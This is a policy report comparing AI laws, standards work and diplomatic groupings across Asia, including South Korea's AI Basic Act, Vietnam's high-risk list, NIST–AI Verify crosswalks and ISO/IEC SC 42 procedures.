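Kazakhstan is the only country that belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica. It has minerals that chipmakers need and a long border with China, so it has good reasons to maintain good relations with both sides. The two memberships are also easy to combine, because WAICO offers training, Pax Silica deals with supply chains, and neither is known to require members to avoid the other. However, none of the ten San Francisco signatories, which form a smaller and more security-minded American group, was among WAICO's 37.

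The Philippines has had more trouble with its choice. Tens of thousands of people there have protested against Pax Silica and a proposed technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026). The government did not sign the San Francisco declaration, though it is unclear whether the protests were the reason.

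This division also exists within ASEAN's AI work. Singapore, which chairs the working group on AI policy, is in the American coalition, while Malaysia, which is to host the AI Safety Network, has signed up to WAICO. The two governments cooperated on AI before either grouping existed, so a split is far from inevitable. ASEAN's consensus rule also gives some protection, because Singapore could block a text that simply copied a Chinese standard and Malaysia could block one that copied an American policy. But the same rule may make it harder for ASEAN to agree on anything specific, particularly a model-testing method that China or the United States has already adopted.

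### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The two powers also talk directly, and in these talks they have come closest to the safety concerns of Bletchley. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the APEC summit.

The main result concerned military AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement would go further than President Biden's November 2024 understanding with Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

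How much further the agreement goes depends on its wording, and Bessent described it in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A ship's defence system that shoots down an incoming drone without a sailor's involvement would break the first rule but probably not the second. Both countries have military reasons to prefer the second version.

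The Chinese account is more cautious. In Xinhua's version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said that the countries should communicate more about AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's proposal and does not mention an agreement on military decisions. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported a broader deal on AI safety, but neither Bessent nor Xinhua described one. Both presidents seem to support human control in principle, but they do not appear to have published a binding commitment to it.

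Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found that disagreements over chips and export controls remained unresolved despite the warm mood. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence.

The meetings may explain why "AI" nearly disappeared from APEC's leaders' texts. The Trump administration now prefers the term "super intelligence", and the White House said in September that Xi had agreed to use it. But in Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi talked about "artificial intelligence" and Trump about "super intelligence". If American negotiators could no longer accept the old term and others disliked the new one, "digital and emerging technologies" would have been an obvious compromise. The change would then be more a matter of vocabulary than a retreat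 from the subject, although that would not explain why China's call for safe and trusted development also disappeared.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they want the military understanding to last, their officials could use the new channel to write down which actions count as "major" and what a human has to do before one begins. Specifying the human's role would matter because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision but has very little control over it.

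## Why national AI laws in Asia are hard to align

ASEAN, APEC and WAICO have not changed national law, so a company that works across Asia still has to follow each country's AI rules. South Korea and Vietnam have broad AI laws with penalties. Japan's law mostly gives tasks to the government, China has binding rules for particular kinds of service, and Singapore and India rely mainly on voluntary guidance. These texts use many of the same terms, but they differ on which systems are risky, who needs protection and how far the state should control AI.

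### The rules side by side

*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), a study of the South Korean law, distinguishes "horizontal" laws, which apply one set of rules to AI in every sector, from approaches that adapt rules to particular uses. South Korea and Vietnam have followed the EU in passing horizontal laws, while China, India, Japan and Singapore have preferred adapting rules to particular uses. The tables show the position in early December 2026.

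| Country | Main text | Legal force and scope | Start date | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Binding on companies that develop AI or provide AI products and services, including foreign ones | 22 January 2026, with most fines deferred for at least a year | Fines of up to 30 million won (about US$20,000); corrective or suspension orders |
| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence | Binding on developers, providers, deployers and users, Vietnamese or foreign | 1 March 2026, with extra time for existing systems | Administrative or criminal; the law leaves the size of fines to the government |
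| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Binding, but mostly on the government | June 2025, in full from September 2025 | None |
| China | Interim measures on generative AI; labelling measures | Binding on AI services for the public and, for labels, on online platforms | 15 August 2023; 1 September 2025 | Those in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law |
| Singapore | Model AI governance frameworks | Voluntary, for organisations that build or use AI | 2020 (second edition), 2024 and 2026 | None |
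| India | AI Governance Guidelines | Voluntary; existing laws still apply | 5 November 2025 | None of their own |
| Australia | Bill promised for early 2027 | Not yet law | None yet | Not yet known |

| Country | What counts as high risk | Compute threshold for advanced models | Main duties for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas, such as hiring and transport | 10²⁶ operations, plus two further conditions | Disclose and label AI; manage risks and keep records for high-impact systems |
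| Vietnam | 46 types of system on the prime minister's list | None | Classify systems, label content and report incidents; assess high-risk systems before use |
| Japan | No such category | None | Cooperate with government measures |
| China | No general category, but extra checks on services that can sway public opinion | None | Control content, register some services and label AI output |
| Singapore | The company's own judgement of probability and severity | None | None that bind |
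| India | No fixed category | None | Obey existing laws |

Australia is absent from the second table because it has no text to compare yet.

### South Korea's narrow reading of a broad law

South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* looks strict on paper. In the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), high-impact AI includes AI used for judgments that significantly affect a person's rights, "such as employment and loan assessments". That wording seems to cover most software that ranks job applicants.

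The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, interprets it much more narrowly. Its January 2026 guideline treats hiring AI as high-impact only if it is fully automated, according to Park. The ministry also says that few current uses qualify apart from fully self-driving cars. It has generally deferred investigations and fines for at least a year, except for serious social harm such as deaths or human-rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argued before the Act took effect that the government was neutralising it by delaying its consequences and reducing its reach.

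The EU's AI Act makes companies protect the people a system affects, whereas South Korea's Act mostly protects "users", which the ministry takes to include companies that buy AI for their own business. Park gives the example of a developer whose hiring software is resold by a second firm to an employer. Under the ministry's reading, the developer and reseller must protect the employer, but none of the three has to protect the applicant. Park chaired a group that drafted amendments to the Act and so is not neutral, but the example shows a real gap in the Act's protection.

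Employers may not be entirely safe relying on that reading. In *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law*, the employment lawyer Daniel Rhim warns that the Act may cover those who deploy AI tools that materially affect people's rights. Rhim bases this on the statute's broad wording, whereas Park relies on the ministry's guideline. The guideline is a better indication of what officials will do next year, but the ministry can change it without a vote in parliament.

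The Act has separate safety duties for advanced models. They apply to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, use state-of-the-art technology and pose risks that could broadly affect life, safety or basic rights. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁵ calculations and be exempt. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁶ and reach the threshold, though it might be only slightly more capable. The number of calculations is easy to check, but it is a rough measure of danger, especially as developers learn to train more capable models with the same number.

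South Korea is still amending its AI Basic Act. Amendments on public purchasing of AI and support for vulnerable groups took effect on 21 July (이데일리, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026). Legislators introduced nine more bills between 22 June and 3 August (안, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 2026). One would add AI that assigns work to employees to the high-impact category, and another would let the state designate models that threaten national security.

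The ministry is also revising its guideline on high-impact AI. It aims to finish in January 2027 and publish by the middle of that year, according to 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The promised year without fines ends on 22 January. Unless the ministry extends it, companies could face fines under a guideline that the ministry is about to replace.

### Vietnam's list of risky systems

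Vietnam's law has three levels of risk. High-risk systems can seriously harm people, organisations or the state, and medium-risk systems can confuse or manipulate people who do not realise that they are dealing with AI. Everything else is low-risk. The law also bans some uses outright, such as exploiting the weaknesses of children or disabled people to harm them (full text in *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026, from VGP, the government's news portal). South Korea's Act contains no such bans.

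Vietnam's general definition of high risk matters less than it seems. *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* by Nam Dương explains that a decree in force since May limits the category to systems on a list issued by the prime minister. The list took effect on 15 August 2026. Of its 46 entries, 31 concern transport, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). The others are in education, ethnic and religious affairs, healthcare, banking and the courts. A listed system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before anyone uses it. An outside body must assess some systems, while providers can assess others themselves.

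In Vietnam, existing systems generally have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance. New systems on the list also have until 1 March 2027 if they begin operating within six months of the list taking effect, so many of the country's strictest rules have yet to be tested.

Vietnam has stricter compensation rules than South Korea. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must normally pay the victim and can then try to recover the money from the provider or developer. A Vietnamese bank buying a credit-scoring system listed as high-risk therefore has a strong reason to ask how well the seller tested it, and a contract clause may matter more to the seller than any fine.

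### Lighter and narrower rules elsewhere

Japan's Act sets up a government headquarters for AI and calls for a national plan. Companies must cooperate with government measures, and officials can investigate harmful uses and offer advice, but the Act contains no fines. Its main sanction is publicity, which may affect a well-known Japanese company more than a small foreign one.

India's guidelines leave AI to each sector's regulators and conclude that, for now, "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed". Since February 2026, however, India's internet regulations have required platforms to label synthetic content. Singapore also uses existing law, along with three voluntary frameworks. The latest, published in January 2026, covers AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

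China's rules are binding but narrower than a general AI law. The 2023 measures make providers of public generative AI services responsible for the content their systems produce. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Companies that use a model only internally are exempt. The labelling measures require visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden ones in its metadata. Park thinks China is unlikely to adopt a single horizontal law.

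### One chatbot in four countries

Suppose a company sells employers a chatbot that answers job-seekers' questions, reads their applications and ranks them. The chatbot produces only text, and the company launches the same version in South Korea, Vietnam, Japan and Singapore in December 2026.

In South Korea, the company first has to decide whether the chatbot is high-impact. If the chatbot rejects applicants by itself, it probably is. The company must then manage the risks, explain results as far as is technically possible, protect users, put people in charge of oversight and keep records. It should also try to assess the effect on fundamental rights, though there is no fine for failing to do so. If a recruiter makes each decision, the chatbot is probably not high-impact, and the company mainly has to disclose and label its use of AI. An on-screen notice can do both while people use the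 chatbot within the service.

A company could therefore avoid most of the South Korean duties by adding a recruiter, perhaps even one who approves each rejection in 30 seconds.

In Vietnam, recruitment is not on the high-risk list, so the strictest duties do not apply to the chatbot, even if it rejects people without human review. It is probably medium-risk, because an applicant might mistake it for a person. The company must design it to tell applicants that they are talking to AI. Before launch, the company must also write a classification dossier and notify the science ministry through an online portal. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) notes that by early June officials had neither opened the portal nor announced another way to file. If a serious incident occurs, the company must send a first report within 72 hours in urgent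 cases and within five working days in others.

In Japan and Singapore, the company doesn't need an AI licence or have to file an AI dossier. It must still obey the ordinary laws on personal data and recruitment, which cover much of what could go wrong for an applicant. Each government also has voluntary guidance, which a large employer may require the company to follow before signing a contract.

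The company can reuse quite a lot of its work:

| Work | Can the company reuse it? |
|---|---|
| Technical description of the system | Mostly. Vietnam recognises equivalent international documents |
| Risk management plan | Mostly. South Korea's version resembles the US NIST framework, as does Singapore's approach |
| Notice that the applicant is talking to AI | Yes, after translation |
| Personal data assessment | Partly. In Vietnam it can replace the classification dossier or form part of it, but data laws differ |
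| Tests for errors and bias | The method, but not the results, because languages and applicants differ |
| Decision on the level of risk | No. Each country has its own categories |
| Notice to the government | No. Of the four, only Vietnam requires one for this chatbot |
| Local representative | No. South Korea requires one from large foreign providers, such as those with a million users there |

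A company can reuse most of its engineering documents across countries, but its lawyers have to start again in each one. A large company can afford the repeated legal work. A start-up with one lawyer might launch in Japan and Singapore and leave South Korea and Vietnam for later, even though neither of those two countries' laws forbids its product.

### Different definitions

South Korea and Vietnam define AI in almost the same words, as the electronic performance of human abilities such as learning, reasoning, perception and judgment, but their laws differ beyond that definition. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) similarly finds that Vietnam's law uses many terms like those in the EU's AI Act but differs from it in many places.

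Vietnam calls the employer in the chatbot example a deployer, because it uses AI in its business, and gives it duties, while South Korea's ministry calls the same employer a user and gives it protection. A contract that makes the employer responsible for telling applicants about AI would fit Vietnam's law well, but in South Korea it would impose a duty on the party the law is meant to protect.

Vietnam's and South Korea's rules are most alike on loans. A system that grants credit without a credit officer's approval is high-risk in Vietnam, and some automated loan decisions are high-impact in South Korea. Human involvement also matters under both sets of rules. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) observes that many listed systems are high-risk only where their output is the sole basis for a decision, "without meaningful human review". Neither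 country has much to gain from defining "meaningful" on its own.

A common standard could remove a good part of this obstacle. It could set shared terms for the developer, seller and business user, and a test for human review based on measures such as the time a reviewer spends on each case and how often they overrule the system. Labelling is another good candidate. Vietnam requires providers to put machine-readable marks on audio, images and video, and requires deployers to tell people about content that could mislead them. One of the South Korean bills that 안 describes would divide these duties similarly, and China already uses both visible and hidden labels. But a standard could not settle whether hiring belongs on the high-risk list, because that depends on what each government thinks the law is for.

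### Different aims

South Korea's Act is meant to protect dignity and rights and to strengthen the country's competitiveness. The government has recently given more weight to competitiveness. It renamed the body that oversees the Act from the "National AI Committee" to the "National AI Strategy Committee", which IAPP interprets as a shift from oversight to growth. Japan showed its preference in the title of its law, which refers to promoting the research and use of AI.

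Vietnam's list of high-risk AI systems includes seven kinds of system for ethnic and religious affairs, as well as teaching systems that follow the school curriculum but draw on "uncontrolled data sources" (Thuy Dung, 2026, *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems*). A tutoring chatbot that uses the open internet could therefore be high-risk in Vietnam, while a system that rejects job applicants is not. South Korea's guideline treats fully automated hiring as high-impact and limits its education category to tests, exams and student records. Vietnam's choice makes sense if its government worries about what children read as well as how schools grade them.

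China's generative AI measures go further in controlling content, requiring output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbidding material that undermines state power. If a user asks a chatbot about a banned protest, Chinese officials may expect it to refuse, while a tester in Japan could reasonably mark the refusal as a fault. A shared test could record how often the chatbot refuses, but the two countries would still disagree about whether a high refusal rate was good.

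Governments with different aims can still agree on narrow subjects, as APEC's members have on scams. A standard for measuring how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice would suit Vietnam and South Korea equally well. A standard for political speech would fail, and trying to include one could also prevent agreement on the medical standard.

### Unequal state capacity

Even a rich government struggles to turn a short law into instructions that companies can follow. South Korea asked four public bodies to write five guidelines, with help from about 80 experts, but companies still had questions. The official help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, and 212 of them (46 per cent) concerned the transparency rules, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. These are requests for help, not violations, so the figure may partly reflect a help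 desk that works. But it also shows how much effort a disclosure rule can need, even though disclosure is among the simpler duties in the Act.

Vietnam has chosen a more demanding system and has less time to build it. The government needs inspectors for high-risk systems, independent bodies to certify some of them and a working portal for medium- and high-risk ones. The decree took effect on 1 May, before the prime minister had issued the list or the portal existed, so a provider that was ready to comply could have had nowhere to send its dossier.

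Laos or Timor-Leste would struggle to run either system without more trained auditors and regulators. A common standard would save such countries the work of writing technical rules, but it would not pay for inspectors, and without them the standard would in practice be much like ASEAN's voluntary guide. Sharing a few assessors across borders would help more, provided the governments involved trusted them.

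### Data rules

If the chatbot's maker wants to improve its product with applications from all four countries, it has to follow four personal-data laws as well as any AI rules. Vietnam's AI law forbids training or running AI on data collected in breach of data-protection, copyright or cybersecurity law, so using data collected with a faulty consent form can violate the AI law too.

Data from one country is hard to remove from a model once the model has been trained on it. If 2,000 of 50,000 applications came from Vietnam without proper consent, the company could quickly delete the files, but the trained model would keep whatever it had learned from them. Retraining without those applications might be the only convincing remedy. A careful company may therefore keep separate models for separate countries, which makes it harder to use test results from one country in another.

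If every company followed a common standard for recording where its data came from and what people had agreed to, a regulator could check the records quickly. Moving data out of a country that restricts transfers would still require a change in national law or a binding agreement such as DEFA, which covers data governance but has not yet taken effect.

Vietnam's law fits well with DEFA's protection of source code, because providers need not disclose source code, detailed algorithms or a model's parameters when they account for a system. But the same law lets inspectors ask for logs and training data when they investigate an incident. Its confidentiality rules also mention source code among the material that officials may hold, so inspectors might still see a company's code.

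### Sovereignty and non-interference

Vietnam devotes a chapter of its AI law to "national artificial intelligence sovereignty". The state will pay for computing power, shared data and language models in Vietnamese and minority languages. The prime minister issues a list of important applications in essential sectors that must run on national AI infrastructure. Private investors can help fund that infrastructure, so the servers need not be state-owned. But a hospital group that runs one AI system for all of Southeast Asia from a data centre in Singapore might have to build a separate version for Vietnam.

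No technical standard can remove a rule like this, because the rule's purpose is to keep control within the country. A standard could only make the separate version cheaper to build and test.

ASEAN's principle of non-interference also makes alignment politically difficult. If the Philippines thought that Vietnam's list left job applicants unprotected, its officials could raise this politely but would be unlikely to press it. Governments that avoid criticising each other's laws find it hard to negotiate common ones, because negotiating means telling a neighbour that its rule is worse. Vietnam's law still leaves an opening by encouraging international cooperation on recognising conformity assessments, since accepting a neighbour's test results hurts national pride less than accepting its definition of risk.

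### Dependence on foreign models

Many Asian governments are writing rules for technology that foreign companies built. When Park wrote in early 2026, no South Korean model had reached the Act's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Outside estimates put two American models above it, xAI's Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (3.8 × 10²⁶), so South Korea had in effect written safety duties for foreign companies.

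Those companies have influence of their own. Park reports that the South Korean government carefully considered the views of the Business Software Alliance, a lobby group for software companies, partly because South Korea is a US ally, could face trade disputes and needs access to the best American technology. The group had asked for clearer limits on investigations and a clearer division of duties between developers and deployers. These requests were reasonable, and Park makes a similar criticism of how the Act divides duties. But a government that fears losing access to a model will find it harder to impose conditions on its developer.

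Vietnam has avoided part of the problem by regulating AI systems rather than models. Under its decree, a model has no risk level until someone builds it into a particular system. If a foreign model helps a user with a cyberattack, officials can more easily pursue the Vietnamese chatbot provider than the foreign developer, although the provider may know little about how the model was trained. The provider cannot fix the model's weaknesses and can only filter its output or choose another supplier.

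A shared standard could give smaller countries more bargaining power. A developer might ignore a request for test results from Vietnam alone but answer one made jointly by South Korea, Vietnam, Japan and Singapore in the same format, since one report would serve four markets. Inspectors would still lack access to the model, and the US or Chinese government could still object.

### The case for different rules

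Some of this disagreement may be useful, because nobody knows yet which AI rules work best, and a region that copied one law in 2024 would have copied its mistakes. South Korea, for example, took the term "high-impact AI" from a Canadian bill that lapsed in January 2025. It also modelled much of its Act on an EU law, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that law's strictest duties by up to 16 months. People now disagree about who counts as a user under South Korea's Act, and if all of Asia had adopted its text at once, every country would have the same dispute.

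Different rules also let governments learn by comparing results. Suppose, using invented figures, that researchers sample AI-generated videos before and after South Korea begins to impose fines, and find that the share with a proper label rises from 40 to 70 per cent. In Japan, which has no such fines, the share rises from 35 to 45 per cent over the same period. The fines might then explain about 20 of the 30 percentage points in South Korea, with the other 10 coming from changes that affected both countries. This estimate could be too low, because a company that adds labels for South Korea may find it simpler to add them everywhere, which would also raise the Japanese figure.

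The argument for diversity in national AI laws depends on someone collecting data on how those laws work. Governments learn little from different rules if each defines an incident differently or keeps its incident reports secret. They could keep their own laws and still agree on what to measure, which would be much easier than agreeing on the laws.

Differences between national rules also burden some groups more than others. Small companies pay more, relative to their size, to comply with each extra set of rules, and people in the country with the weaker rule are harmed while others learn from the results. An unfair rejection by a hiring chatbot matters a great deal to the applicant, but a government can notice the pattern and change the rule. The case for letting countries experiment is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because one country's lax rule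 could harm all the others and there might be no chance to correct it.

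## Crosswalks, ISO standards and mutual recognition

Governments can keep different AI rules and still make it cheaper for companies to follow several sets of them. They can publish a crosswalk, which maps the requirements of one framework to those of another, so that a company can reuse its paperwork. They can also help write an international standard and refer to it in their own rules, or sign a mutual recognition agreement and accept each other's certificates. Asian governments have published several AI crosswalks and do a good deal of work on standards, but they do not appear to have signed a mutual recognition agreement for AI.

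### The AI Verify crosswalks

Singapore's AI Verify is a checklist, with software for some of the tests, that companies use to assess their own AI systems. IMDA and Singapore's data protection commission launched it for traditional AI in May 2022, and it has covered generative AI since May 2025, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. The current version has 106 checks under eleven principles. Each check describes a process and the documents that would prove the company has it, and the company answers "yes", "no" or "N/A". There is no pass mark, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*.

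In October 2023 IMDA and NIST, the US standards agency, mapped AI Verify to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. According to MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, this was the first joint mapping either government had completed with another. The mapping is coarse, with 19 broad categories set beside lists of AI Verify sections (NIST, 2023). The row on risk culture alone cites all of Singapore's sections on fairness and safety, so a company can learn from it that the frameworks overlap, but not what it still has to do. The mapping also leaves out AI Verify's technical tests, because NIST's framework has no testing software to match them to.

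The second US-Singapore crosswalk, in NIST (2025), is much more detailed. It gives at least one AI Verify check for each of 212 actions that NIST suggests for managing the risks of generative AI, but has no column for how closely each check matches its action. One check, Safety 4.3.1, on documenting the risks of each use, appears beside twelve different actions, so a company might be tempted to count a single "yes" twelve times.

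### One requirement, line by line

In GV-1.3-003, one of the 212 actions, NIST suggests that developers plan how to test whether a highly capable model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Governments met at Bletchley to discuss this kind of danger. The crosswalk matches the action to a single AI Verify check, Safety 4.4.1.

| NIST's action GV-1.3-003 | AI Verify's check Safety 4.4.1 | What happens to the requirement |
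|---|---|---|
| Begin before developing the model | Assess general risks while building the model, and misuse before deployment | Weaker, because the misuse test can wait until after training |
| Write a test plan | Show evidence of a process for monitoring risk | Roughly kept |
| Write a response policy | No equivalent | Lost |
| Repeat the evaluation periodically | Monitor risks continuously, including after launch | Kept |
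| Cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information, and hacking | Gives both as examples of misuse | Kept |
| No equivalent | Assign a reviewer who knows how people will use the model | Added |

Suppose a developer in Singapore trains a model for six months, tests in the final week whether it can help someone make biological weapons, and files the results. The developer can reasonably answer "yes" to Safety 4.4.1. If an American customer asks whether it has carried out GV-1.3-003, it should answer "no", because it had no test plan when it began training and never decided what it would do if the test went badly. By the final week it has also spent most of its money, which makes it harder to cancel the launch.

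Other parts of AI Verify address some of what this row leaves out. Safety 4.5.2, for example, covers plans for responding to incidents, but a company using the crosswalk would have to find that check itself.

Another row is a much closer match. NIST's action GV-1.3-007 is a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk, and the matching check, Safety 4.3.1, lists such a plan as evidence in almost the same words. The expanded AI Verify came out in the same week as the crosswalk, so IMDA probably wrote some of NIST's language into its checks. The best matches in the table may therefore result from Singapore changing its framework rather than from two frameworks agreeing independently.

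### Japan's mapping and the problem of updates

In 2024, Japan's AI safety institute and NIST published two crosswalks between NIST's framework and Japan's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business. *Crosswalk 1*, from April, sets the two countries' definitions side by side. *Crosswalk 2*, from September, compares 39 topics and, unlike the Singapore table, has a column for similarities and differences.

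For 33 of the 39 topics, that column contains only "No differences noted", which a footnote defines as no major conceptual difference, though smaller ones may exist. The other six entries are more useful. On retiring an AI system, for instance, NIST emphasises ways to shut the system down safely, while Japan's guidelines concentrate on what a company must tell people after the service ends. A company could give its Japanese customers adequate notice and still lack a safe shutdown procedure.

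Crosswalks also go out of date. Japan's crosswalks with NIST date from the first version of its guidelines. Japan issued version 1.1 in March 2025, according to CSIS (2025), and TIMEWELL's *What Actually Changed in Version 1.2 of Japan's AI Business Operator Guidelines* (2026) describes a further revision.

Singapore has the same difficulty with its mapping to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, including its policies, staff and suppliers. Three of the ten rows in AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) refer only to a twelfth section of AI Verify, on organisational matters, which is no longer in the 2025 edition. At least some of that section's content has moved. The check on data, tools, computing power and staff is now under accountability, but a company following the 2024 table would look for it in the old section.

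NIST's public list, *Crosswalk Documents*, also includes a mapping of a South Korean guidebook for trustworthy AI. NIST does not endorse the frameworks on the list or promise that either side of a crosswalk fully covers the other. A company could in theory use the American framework to map Japan's guidelines to Singapore's, but it would lose some requirements at each step. If each crosswalk kept a hypothetical 80 per cent of the requirements and the losses were independent, only 64 per cent would remain after both.

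### How SC 42 makes a standard

ISO and IEC write most of their joint AI standards in the committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which dates from 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, and the American one, ANSI, provides the secretariat, according to ISO. Many of the experts who draft the standards work for companies, universities or research institutes.

A project often begins as a preliminary item in one of the committee's working groups. In April 2024, for example, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) registered an item on removing identifying details from training data, supported an Indian expert as its editor and called for others to join. If the project goes ahead, the working group writes a draft, the national bodies comment on it and the experts revise it. The national bodies then vote on a nearly finished text. Approval requires two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members, with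 no more than a quarter of all votes against. If 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, eight votes against are enough to stop the text, whereas in ASEAN, which decides by consensus, one government can block a decision.

The process is slow. At the same April 2024 meeting, the committee set a target of publishing an amendment in October 2026, 30 months later. ASEAN's working group produced its generative AI guide in ten months, although engineers could not test a product against that guide as they could against a technical standard.

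In April 2026, Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard method for testing generative AI (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). The proposal covers benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The aim is to let different testers repeat each other's work and compare the results. The standard was "yet to be confirmed" when the committee met that month.

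Laboratories can report very different failure rates for the same chatbot if they use different test methods. Suppose a medical chatbot has a 3 per cent chance of giving a harmful answer each time someone asks it a question. One laboratory asks every question once and reports a failure rate of about 3 per cent. Another asks every question five times and records a failure if any answer is harmful. If the answers are independent, it will report about 14 per cent. A regulator comparing the two reports could conclude that they describe very different chatbots.

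### Asian countries in the standards committees

Singapore, China, South Korea, India and Japan are the most visible Asian participants in this work. JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, listed all five among the voting members for its May 2026 meeting. Singapore was the only ASEAN member on the list. Singapore is also a participating member of SC 42 and hosted its April 2026 meeting, the first in the ASEAN region. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts were due to attend.

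China puts a lot of people into standards work. SESEC (2026) reports that more than 400 representatives attended a December 2025 meeting of China's national counterpart to SC 42, and that a month earlier China hosted the parent committee in Chengdu and sent 29 experts to a meeting of just over 100 delegates. One result of the Chengdu meeting was a new group on computing systems modelled on the brain, led by a Chinese expert. Each national body has one vote regardless of its delegation's size, but a large delegation can supply editors and conveners for more projects than a country with two AI specialists in its standards body can.

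Asian countries have to influence SC 42 through their national standards bodies because the region has no seat of its own. The European Commission and the OECD, among others, have official links to SC 42 that give them access to its documents, but ASEAN and APEC do not. ASEAN has a working group on standards for digital trade, in which Singapore leads on AI. Singapore also planned a workshop with ANSI during the April meeting to train ASEAN officials in AI standards. ASEAN could use the working group to agree on comments before an ISO vote, but the comments would carry little weight until most of its members had a vote or an observer's seat.

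### The Seoul standards summit

ISO, IEC and ITU held the International AI Standards Summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025, hosted by South Korea's standards agency. They had announced it in October 2024, according to ANSI's *Advancing AI Standards Collaboration* (2024). The summit was separate from the series that began at Bletchley, and its main result, the Seoul Statement, is a different text from the Seoul Declaration that governments adopted in May 2024. About 270 people from 49 countries attended, according to ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026). On the opening day, ISO had expected 300 people from 65 countries, according to its *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025).

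In the statement, the three organisations committed to take more account of AI's social effects when they write standards, study how standards relate to human rights, involve a wider range of people in the work, and cooperate with governments and companies on training. Governments took on no duties, and the statement contains no new technical standard or deadline.

The third and fourth commitments could help the smaller Asian countries if they are funded. A database that the three organisations launched with partners before the summit already holds more than 700 AI standards and technical reports, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*. A ministry with only a few AI specialists would benefit more from advice on which standards to adopt than from additional ones.

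The summit also had a modest link to the global AI summits. The Global Network Initiative, which works on rights-based AI governance, wrote in *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025) that it would use ideas and contacts from Seoul to prepare for New Delhi. This is a link between participants and does not show that the Seoul text influenced the New Delhi declaration.

### What mutual recognition would need

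Asia has experience of mutual recognition for simpler products. In 1998, APEC members set up a voluntary arrangement for telecommunications equipment that lets participating economies accept each other's test reports. Telephones are a relatively easy case because the phone sold is the same as the phone tested. Mutual recognition is harder for AI systems because a company may update one every month and sell it in ten languages, so the version in use may differ from the one tested.

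A mutual recognition agreement on AI would first require governments to agree on what to test and how to test it. Otherwise, a government accepting a neighbour's certificate would be relying on a test that measured something different from its own. The governments would also need accreditation, in which an official or independent body checks that a laboratory is competent. A Singaporean official quoted by MLex in April 2026 said that adoption of AI standards depends on "credible testing, certification and accreditation". Singapore already has an accreditation programme for ISO/IEC 42001, but a certificate under that standard covers how an organisation manages its AI and does not show that a particular chatbot gives safe answers.

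In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) approved a joint working group with ISO's committee on conformity assessment to write guidance on designing certification schemes for AI systems. The guidance, ISO/IEC 42007, could give two governments a shared template, but each would still need a domestic law that lets its regulator accept foreign assessment results. Vietnam's AI law encourages international cooperation of this kind but does not amount to an agreement with any particular country.

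The two governments would then have to decide how large an update can be before a company must repeat the test, and which regulator investigates when a certified system harms someone. Because a chatbot can perform differently in each language, it might be wiser to recognise each other's laboratories than their test results. Vietnam could accept that a laboratory in Singapore is competent to run a Vietnamese-language test, and still require it to run one.

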